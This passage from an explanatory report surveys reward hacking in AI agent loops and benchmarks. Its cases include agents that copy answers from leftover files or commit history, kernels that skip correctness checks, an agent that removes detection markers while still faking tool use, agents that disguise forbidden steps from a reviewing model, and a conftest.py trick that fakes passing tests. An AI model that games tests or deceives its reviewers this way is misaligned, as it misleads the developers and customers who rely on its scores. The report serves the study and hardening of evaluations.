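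Written reasoning is limited evidence of why a model used an exploit. Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of Thaman's exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which typically described the exploit as a sensible way to save effort. In one run, R1-Zero read the checking script, inferred that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty model file. It described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short. That could mean that the model understood the check, or that it saw nothing wrong with what it did. The other 28% of episodes contained no rationale, and models sometimes leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning.

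The BlueDot runs may be more informative because they show what changed the behaviour. The sentence threatening disqualification stopped most of the copying without defining cheating, so o3 must already have been able to class copying as cheating. A misunderstanding of the task is therefore an unlikely explanation there. The threat also put the score at risk, which fits the view that the model does what the score rewards. Both can be true here, since a model can recognise that a method breaks the rules and still use it to raise its score.

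The same explanation doesn't fit every case. The models that Chen and colleagues misled with swapped tests often seem to have mistaken the wrong test for a correct one, and the small models in Countdown-Code may have been following little more than a habit learned in training. The difference matters in practice because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but did little to change o3's behavior. Separating the explanations would take experiments that vary the definition of cheating and the penalty independently, on more tasks and models. The BlueDot participant suggests some suitable variants, such as telling the model that a person will audit its solution.

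## The forms it takes, from the answer key to the judge

A model can exploit several parts of the loop, whether or not it knows that it is cheating. It may obtain the answers, get around the tests, tailor its output to a judging model, or exploit a bug in the scoring program. Fixing one of these weaknesses rarely fixes another. For example, hiding the answer key doesn't stop a model from padding its explanations to suit a judge.

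### Finding the answers

An agent in one of Wahi's loops copied its answers from files left by earlier evaluations. The agent reviewed commercial contracts, and a judging model checked its findings against a written expectation for each case. In the early runs the agent could list and open files, and its workspace still held old result files containing these expectations. In one session that Wahi reconstructs from the logs, the agent worked normally for eleven steps, found the task ambiguous, and looked in its working directory. It opened a result file, read the expectation for its current case, and returned the required text word for word. Its reasoning included the sentence "We will output this exact string."

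When it had access to these files, the agent passed all 47 cases. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agent's file tools, it passed 32, or 68.1%. Five smaller suites followed the same pattern.

| Suite | Cases | Score with old result files in reach | Score in a clean sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
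| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The table may overstate the inflation, because the clean runs also took away file tools that the agent needed for legitimate work. One prompt told the agent to read a reference file before it started. Without file tools, four cases timed out on that instruction, and all four passed after the prompt was rewritten. If the clean scores include such timeouts, they are too low. The last row also depends on a single case, and the score of an unchanged suite typically varied by up to one case between runs. Both effects are far too small to explain the gap between 17 cases and 6 on scope misclassification.

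The best evidence of copying came from an authoring mistake in the contract suite, where one case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract produces that answer, yet the runs with perfect scores included it.

A loop can also write this behavior into a prompt. Three times, the proposer drafted an instruction that told the agent to read files or run commands, and an automatic check rejected it. With the old result files still in place, such an instruction could have led every later run to the answers.

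*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes the same weakness in a much larger loop. The authors' company, Poolside, was training its coding model Laguna M.1 by reinforcement learning. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro "leapt 20%" to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the public leaderboard. The earlier score was therefore about 44% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 53% if it means a relative increase.

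Each SWE-Bench Pro task restores a real project's files to their state before its programmers fixed a bug, and the model has to write the fix. But the project's stored history still contained the later commits, including the real fix. In Poolside's example, the model used three commands to search the whole history for a term from the task, check which files the matching commit had changed, and display the full commit.

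The jump looked suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen with it. Poolside removed the later commits from the task environments, but in new sessions the model tried to download the project from GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, it tried package registries and web archives. Some of these attempts failed. Adams and colleagues also found leftover commit history in several related benchmarks.

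Poolside's post gives no score for the model after the repair, so it doesn't show how much of the score increase came from copying. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, gives before-and-after scores for other models on the same benchmark. For the second run, Jain blocked access to the history and to all of the internet except package registries. Cursor also produced the 63% lookup rate given earlier for Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes.

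| Model | Ordinary set-up | Sealed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Lookups accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points that Opus 4.8 scored in the ordinary set-up. Sealing the environment lowered its score by 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks behind those 55 points without looking anything up. The sealed set-up also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, which may explain part of the drop. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, although the largest drop it published on this benchmark was for its own model.

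Looking up a solution is not always an exploit. One agent in Poolside's sessions had to reconstruct a program that renders images, and it found a small published renderer on a programmer's website that solved a similar problem. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's job. Extracting a hidden answer key through error messages or scores, as described earlier, is more clearly an exploit, since no ordinary task requires it.

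### Getting past the checks

A candidate can also earn a high score without knowing any answers if the check on its work is weak. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Sakana claimed that the best kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The scorer timed each kernel and was supposed to confirm that its output was correct.

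Someone outside Sakana examined some of the published kernels and found that they were bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana then admitted in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases the exploit let a kernel skip the correctness check, so it could be fast without producing the right output.

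The company's researchers returned to the problem that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and just five with a fake speed-up of 60 would add about 1.5 to a plain average of 200 tasks.

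A kernel could exploit most of these flaws without tampering with anything. On some tasks the correct outputs are smaller than the rounding errors. If a test tolerates an error of 0.00001 and the correct output is 0.000003, a kernel that returns zero passes. On other tasks the output hardly changes from one random input to the next, so a kernel can return a fixed value. Lange and colleagues also count tasks as flawed when their PyTorch version is needlessly slow. Beating a slow baseline is easier to defend, because the kernel really is faster than the code it replaces, but the speed-up is weak evidence of the kernel's quality.

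Lange and colleagues arrived at 1.49 by dropping the flawed tasks, not by fixing and rerunning them, so it isn't a corrected version of 3.13. It may also overstate how well the kernels work in general, because KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of a single size. When the researchers tried other sizes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed, while kernels for part of an image-recognition network stayed fast.

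Other groups now screen the kernels Sakana published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems that involved taking the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem, reviewing it for gaming, and moving to the next fastest if it failed.

Ordinary software has the same problem. GSO, a benchmark by Shetty and Jain (2025), asks models to speed up real projects. A change succeeds if it passes the project's correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. In the worst case, 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed.

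Sakana also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites the code of its own coding agent. Its developers reported in 2025 that the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, and they set the system to reduce this fault. They had added special markers to the record of tool use so that a detection function could spot false claims. One rewritten agent removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The detection function then reported success, and the agent scored highly even though it still made up tool use.

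AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary code search, found a loophole in a verifier without altering it. Terence Tao, one of several mathematicians who tried the system on dozens of problems in 2025, described a search for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the verifier accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. Four corners within a trillionth of a unit of one another are all practically the same distance from a corner on the far side of the polygon, so they satisfied the verifier without solving the problem. Tao recommended exact arithmetic for such checks and said that designing a verifier without loopholes takes considerable human effort.

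Both accounts come from people who worked with the systems and noticed the exploit themselves. They show that the exploits happened, but not how often they occur in typical runs.

### Pleasing a judging model

Wahi's compliance suites used human decisions as their ground truth. A contract reviewer had decided whether each clause broke the policy, highlighted the offending words and written a short reason. The scorer graded the agent on all three, using a judging model to check whether the agent's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

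The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The padding described earlier added a fixed preamble full of those terms to the start of every explanation, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision at finding defects.

The quality of the explanations is less certain than the contrast suggests, because the judge also failed some good ones. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control the revenue, and the reviewer's was that the target belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. If many of the original failures were like this one, 23.1% was too low, and some of the padded explanations deserved to pass. Precision in finding defects can't resolve this, since it measures a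 different skill. A person would have to grade the explanations from before and after without knowing which were which. The preamble still counts as an exploit, because the agent added it to every explanation, good or bad.

Both rates also come from few cases, since the compliance suites have at most 19. With so few, 23.1% can only be 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0% is impossible with 13 cases. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates must cover different numbers of cases. The rise is too large to dismiss for that reason, but its exact size means little.

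Padding worked because the judge consistently erred in one direction. Wahi found other consistent errors in a judge that rated code from 1 to 5.

| Code | Judge's rating | Human expert's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A service that reserves memory in a busy loop and never releases it | 4 for robustness | 1 |
| A screen component that never closes its event subscriptions | 4 overall | 2 |

A third example was a library that had live passwords in its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised its error handling as defensive.

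Nobody had optimised this code to please the judge, so these are mistakes and not hacks. They do indicate where a loop would find easy points. A proposer that tidied names and added comments could raise the rating without fixing the memory leak.

A judge can also give too much weight to minor errors. One clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for overlooking the semicolon. A loop that learned from this verdict would push the prompt towards emphasizing punctuation.

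Wahi tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions, with tighter definitions, explicit limits for known defects and a step-by-step check. After four rounds, the share of ratings that exactly matched the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% (25 of 54 directories) to 42.6% (23). Making the judge give its reasons before its rating then raised the share to 51.9% (28). These differences are only a few directories, measured once each, so they are better evidence that rewriting the instructions didn't help than of the size of the later gain.

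### Faults in the scoring code

The strangest winner in Wahi's report was a prompt with its contents missing. It came from a loop that optimized the code judge's own prompt. The proposer rewrote the prompt, the judge rated a set of code directories, and the loop kept the version with the smallest mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference scores.

One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a bracketed placeholder. Without criteria, the judge replied in ordinary prose that lacked the rating fields. The scoring program could not read the replies, and its error handling gave every missing rating a 3. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the rewritten prompt.

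An empty prompt can get the best score this way because 3 is the middle of the scale. In an invented example, four directories have reference scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge is off by 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. A constant rating of 3 is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The constant does much better on this measure even though it cannot rank the directories, while the judge at least rates the best one above the worst.

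Wahi's original judge had a higher error than a constant rating of 3 because its ratings were scattered among 4s and 5s. A later version began its six rounds of tuning with an error of 0.67, which a constant 3 would not have beaten if the reference scores were similar. The fallback was therefore a risk mainly while the candidates that didn't rely on it were poor. Comparing every candidate with a constant rating would have revealed the problem immediately.

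This may not count as reward hacking, since no part of the system aimed for this result. The proposer may have accidentally abbreviated the text, as language models sometimes do when they edit long documents. The judge scored as well as it could with an empty rubric, and the fallback worked as its programmer intended.

The definition of reward hacking doesn't mention intent, however, and the loop as a whole kept a change because a quirk of the scoring program rewarded it. A useful way to tell a hack from a lucky result is to repair the scorer and grade the candidate again. If the program had treated an unreadable reply as a failure, the gutted prompt would have come last, so its whole advantage came from the fault. The Ohio rule from the first example would keep its score, because the scorer had counted correctly and the rule had fitted the ten clauses by luck.

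The incident can be called a hack by the loop without being a hack by the model, so it shouldn't count in estimates of how often models try to cheat. An auditor who read the proposer's reasoning for signs of a plan would probably find none.

Faults in scoring code can also push scores down. Another rewrite asked the agent for a list of findings, but the scoring program expected a single object. The agent's classifications were correct, but the program crashed on the list, which either stopped the run or gave the prompt a score of zero. A loop would discard a good prompt because of that zero, and probably nobody would investigate.

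One of Wahi's measures could fail correct answers and pass poor ones. The scorer checked the agent's quotation by dividing the number of distinct words it shared with the reviewer's passage by the number of distinct words in either, and required at least 0.5. Correct answers failed when the agent quoted only the operative sentence. In a hypothetical case, the reviewer highlights 60 distinct words of a 100-word clause. An agent that quotes the 25 words that matter scores 25/60, or 0.42, and fails. An agent that quotes the whole clause scores 60/100 and passes without locating the relevant words. A proposer could discover that method by trying longer quotations.

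### Noise, imitation and misleading the reviewer

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows which reward hacks agents still try when the more obvious ones are blocked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks and combined the improvements into one number. Five agents worked on each problem at once and shared a leaderboard.

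The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, so they had no answer key to copy. Before any training, a reviewing model read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or text written by a stronger model. Even so, the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 sessions (2.4%) and excluded those sessions.

| What the agent did | Sessions |
|---|---|
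| Submitted the same method again and hoped for a luckier score | 26 |
| Wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark | 10 |
| Disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

The counts add up to 44 because some sessions involved more than one kind.

The first kind exploits noise in the scores, much as Anthropic's earlier agents did when they trained many copies of a model and kept the best. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If repeated runs of the same method have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five runs scores on average about 3.5 points above a typical run, even though the model is no better.

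An agent can train a model on data that copies a benchmark's format without seeing any test questions, because the formats of public benchmarks are widely known. The model may then improve on that benchmark and hardly at all elsewhere. One agent planned to describe its new exercises to the reviewer as "genuinely generic" so that they would not look like a copy of IFEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. In another session, the agent noted that its data used the same trick as a sycophancy benchmark, slipping a false belief into the user's question, and decided it could defend this if it varied the wording enough. Both agents were trying to deceive the loop's reviewer rather than its scorer.

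The researchers detected all this from the agents' session records, which included their written reasoning. A program split each record into pieces, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated every piece for suspicion from 1 (entirely legitimate) to 5 (the agent carried out a cheat). Each session took the highest rating of any of its pieces. A session rated 4 or higher counted as an attempt, even if the agent failed or later gave up. A session in which the agent considered a shortcut but rejected it got a 3 and did not count. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged session in full and confirmed or dismissed the rating.

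This second reading can remove false alarms, but it can't recover sessions that the first one missed, so 2.4% is more likely to be too low than too high. The method also relies heavily on agents writing down what they intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or pick out lucky runs.

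The attempts did little damage. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of an already effective method, and none became the method the researchers reported. Honest search benefits from the same luck. The researchers say their best scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. An agent that changes one minor setting between runs gets nearly the same advantage as one that breaks the rules by rerunning an unchanged method.

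### How people noticed

Many of these exploits were noticed because a result looked wrong, such as a perfect score on a suite, a gain on only one benchmark, or implausibly fast kernels. A modest exploit doesn't stand out in this way. If the contract agent had copied answers for only half of the cases it would otherwise have failed, it would have scored about 84% and looked like a good reviewer. The known cases therefore probably over-represent crude exploits, and counting them does not show how common each form is.

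The field reports are also weak evidence in other ways. Wahi's has a single author and describes private systems built on one family of models, with each score measured once. Its only control is the clean sandbox, and it has no comparison such as a second loop without the fault. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the gutted prompt, but also lists the incident among 13 that automatic checks rejected or reversed. The human audit is the more believable account, because a check that had rejected the prompt would not have let it win. Poolside's post has three named authors, but it also describes the company's own system without a control.

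| Part of the loop | Form | Case | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Copying old result files | Wahi's contract agent | Perfect score, including a case with no honest solution |
| Stored answers | Copying the real fix from project history | Laguna M.1, Adams and colleagues | One benchmark rose and the others did not |
| Feedback | Crashing a program to read the answers | GPT-5.3-Codex, Lu and colleagues | An auditing agent read the session |
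| Correctness check | Avoiding the check through a memory exploit | Sakana AI's first kernels | An outsider examined the kernels |
| Correctness check | Satisfying a loose tolerance | AlphaEvolve's polygon | Corners in almost the same place |
| Detection function | Removing the markers it relied on | Darwin Gödel Machine | The developers could trace each change to the code |
| Judging model | Padding explanations with favoured terms | Wahi's compliance agent | The pass rate rose but precision did not |
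| Scoring program | Unreadable replies that each earned a 3 | Wahi's gutted prompt | A person audited the winning prompt |
| Random variation | Resubmitting an unchanged method | Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | The agents' written reasoning |
| Benchmark design | Training on lookalike data | Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | The agents' written reasoning |
| Reviewing model | Disguising a forbidden step | Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | The agents' written reasoning |

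## What exploited scores do to the choice of systems

When nobody notices an exploit, its effect stays in the score that developers use to decide which system to keep.

| Candidate | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 72 |
| B | 74 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 96, through an exploit |

The loop keeps C, which is 14 points worse than B. A candidate picked at random would have been only about 5 points worse than B on average.

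The exploit puts C, the worst candidate, in first place, and developers who trust its score of 96 overestimate their system by 36 points. It also makes the loop favour a candidate that exploits its scorer, and C may carry that behaviour into the next round or into real use.

One harm can occur without the others. When Jain sealed SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 both lost points, but Opus stayed ahead. The ordinary scores were too high but ranked these two models correctly. If C's true quality were 76, the ranking would also be correct, but the loop would still have chosen the candidate that exploits.

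### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

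Sol cheated so often that the estimate depends mainly on what happens to those runs.

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

In working time, the estimates run from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

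The suite has few long tasks, so how a handful of runs are judged can shift the whole estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, but only to 31. According to The Decoder, just five take 16 hours or more.

Each way of counting depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without the exploit. Counting the runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, assumes that Sol would have failed all of them. That is probably too harsh, since Thaman's results suggest that models often exploit tasks that they could do honestly. Counting the runs as successes assumes that Sol would have succeeded at all of them. Discarding the runs would be neutral only if Sol had cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. This helps explain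 why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Getting the right figure would require new runs with the exploits closed. Even then, the result would depend somewhat on the set-up, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats.

Sol's rank also depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimate of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks behind it if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if cheating counts as success.

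### Decisions that depend on a threshold

Developers use such measurements to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR judged that Sol did not meet this threshold, but it relied on other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

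That judgement may well be right, but it no longer rested on the independent measurement, and some of the evidence used instead came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR understood this review to cover only confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

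Suppose a rule demands extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. If Sol's cheating counts as success, the rule applies, and the developer may delay a harmless model or pay for protection it doesn't need. If the cheating counts as failure, Sol stays well under the limit, even if it could complete 60-hour tasks without cheating. Undetected exploits therefore raise the estimate of a model's ability, while detected ones that score zero can lower it. Scoring an exploit as zero also discards evidence of ability, because finding and extracting hidden source code takes skill.

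An underestimate is the more dangerous error when a threshold limits dangerous abilities, because it lets a risky model through. When the threshold is a minimum standard, such as the accuracy a medical program must reach before hospitals use it, an overestimate is more dangerous. Candidate C, for example, would clear a minimum of 90 although its true quality is 60.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and distort research priorities.

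### Benchmarks that an agent can beat without solving anything

Companies and customers also compare models on public benchmarks, where an exploit can put a worse model ahead of a better one. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an audit by UC Berkeley researchers led by doctoral student Hao Wang. They built an agent that exploited the scorers of eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task. It scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of computer use).

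Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) then automated the work with BenchJack, described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. In this system, a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its weaknesses and writes a working exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, again without solving anything.

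A nine-line exploit can fake passing test results on SWE-bench. A model submits a change to a project's code, and the evaluator runs the project's tests in the same container as the changed code. The evaluator first restores the test files it knows about but leaves any new file in place. PyTest, which runs the tests, automatically loads a file named conftest.py if it finds one. A submission can include a conftest.py that changes every test's result to a pass, and the evaluator then marks the task as solved.

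BenchJack found 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks, and most affected either one task or every task. A flaw in one task hardly changes the total score, but a flaw in the shared infrastructure can make the whole benchmark exploitable. The most common major flaws were that the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, or that the evaluator trusted output the agent could alter.

Both audits show how exposed these benchmarks are, but not how often models exploit them. The researchers set out to find exploits, so a near-perfect exploit score is no evidence that any published result is false. The scores also depend on how well the researchers searched. The exploit score on OSWorld was 73% in the first audit and more than 90% in the second.

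An exploit changes a ranking only if some models use it more than others. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. Like Poolside's model, it had copied answers from the projects' commit histories, and these made up about a quarter of its correct answers. They are worth about 20 points, so without the copying the model would have scored between 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those tasks it could have solved unaided. That range is wide enough to put it ahead of many competitors or behind them.

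Repairing a benchmark may restore its ranking of systems only briefly. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the flaws, and almost every original exploit stopped working. When they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web navigation. Those two may still have exploits that BenchJack did not find.

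### Two benchmarks that OpenAI recommended and dropped

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination, not exploits by agents, but the effect on anyone choosing a model is much the same.

OpenAI's audit had found faults in 82 problems. Some tests required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name the task never mentions, and others checked for features the task description left out. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6% on the full set of 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model without advance knowledge of the answers could solve at most about 14 more problems. Differences between the leading models' scores could easily reflect what each had seen in training.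 GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was supposed to fix.

Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the tests, but OpenAI reported that the tests reject correct solutions. The mistake matters because the first fault raises scores and the second lowers them.

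SWE-Bench Pro did not stay useful for long either. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark after estimating in an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

With about 30% of tasks broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be genuine, since a task with a vague description can still be solved. Others may be incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were too loose, a flaw the human reviewers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the reviewing agents in 4.1%. Copying from commit histories could account for more. A customer who chose a coding model because it led by two or three points on either benchmark had little reason to trust the ranking.

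### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A ranking can also go wrong when the scorer works as intended but companies choose which scores to publish. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each system. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

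To see how much luck is involved, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so the difference is ordinary noise, but it is enough to move a model several places. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

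The size of the effect in practice is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best score rose with the number of versions tested, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the Arena, estimates the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

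Part of the disagreement is about how much of the gain to count as error. The simulated versions differ in true skill, so part of the best one's gain comes from being a better model, and LMArena thinks it is good to help companies find that model. Only the part due to luck is an error, and new votes correct it. New votes can't correct an advantage that exists only on the Arena. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a larger share of Arena data, its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

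Access was also unequal. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could test several versions, while the stronger family's developer could submit only one. Both sides of the dispute have a stake in the Arena, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it, and LMArena runs it.

Many comparisons between models don't report a margin of error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results.

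### How exploiting systems gain ground

A loop that keeps C also keeps whatever led C to exploit the scorer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such an agent works alongside others.

The researchers first trained small open-weight models on documents about the testing software, then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a weak evaluator. The models learned to pass without solving the problems. One mostly submitted a conftest.py file like the one that defeats SWE-bench. Another mostly ended the test program early and reported success. Other coding agents without this training then saw up to ten of a hacking agent's passing submissions to other problems before writing their own code.

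The table gives the share of the new agents' submissions that contained a known exploit, passed the weak evaluator and failed a strict one, after ten examples.

| Agent that saw the examples | conftest.py examples | Early-exit examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
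| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the conftest.py exploit spread more easily than a bare exit command because the file looks like reusable test setup, while the command has no obvious connection to the problem. An agent with a low rate in the table may still use exploits. When GPT-5.5 failed a problem, received the error output and tried again, it went on to use an exploit in 24.9% of those cases.

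An exploit can also persist after the original hacking agent has left, if each agent learns from the one before. Suppose that a small fraction x of the passing submissions are hacks, and each new agent reads k submissions. The chance that it reads a hacked one is about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ, about kθx of all attempts are hacks that pass. If a fraction u of attempts pass honestly, the hacked fraction of the next set of passing submissions is about

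$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x.$$

Hacking spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of problems that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 1.25 when agents solve 40% of the problems honestly and 0.63 when they solve 80%. Honest solutions dilute the hacks, so hacking spreads most easily on problems that agents find hard. The formula assumes a fixed chance of copying, which is probably optimistic. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying the exploit became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

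Hu and colleagues also tested orchestrators, models that assign tasks to other agents. For each task, an orchestrator chose one of four coders after seeing their earlier submissions and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the hacking coder more often than they chose the same model without its hacking training. The orchestrators did not hack, but they relied on pass records that hacking had improved. In a shared project, giving the hacking coder more work also exposes the other coders to more hacked code.

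In another test, a model combined the work of all four coders into one solution. Hacked code sometimes survived when no honest coder had passed the evaluator, but almost never when one had. The researchers deliberately created the first hacking agents, so the study can't show how often hacking starts or spreads in ordinary projects. It also covers only three exploits and one type of programming problem.

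In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their coding rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. Hu and colleagues reported that the models sometimes gave apparently safe final answers after misaligned reasoning. This spread of misbehaviour matters most when the candidate is a model, because nobody can simply delete a habit from its weights.

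In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

Rejecting every candidate caught cheating can also backfire, because any that cheat undetected remain. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would similarly be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

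### Whether a sealed final test is enough

Someone could object that exploits during development are harmless if the final test stays sealed, as it did in the Meta-Agent Challenge. C would score about 60 on a sealed test, so the developers would know how well it actually performs.

But a correct score for C doesn't give the developers B. They could still choose well if they kept all three candidates and ran each on the sealed test, but most loops make many choices before that point, based on the development score. A sealed test can show that the lookup table in SpecBench was worthless, but it can't recover the compilers that the search might have produced instead.

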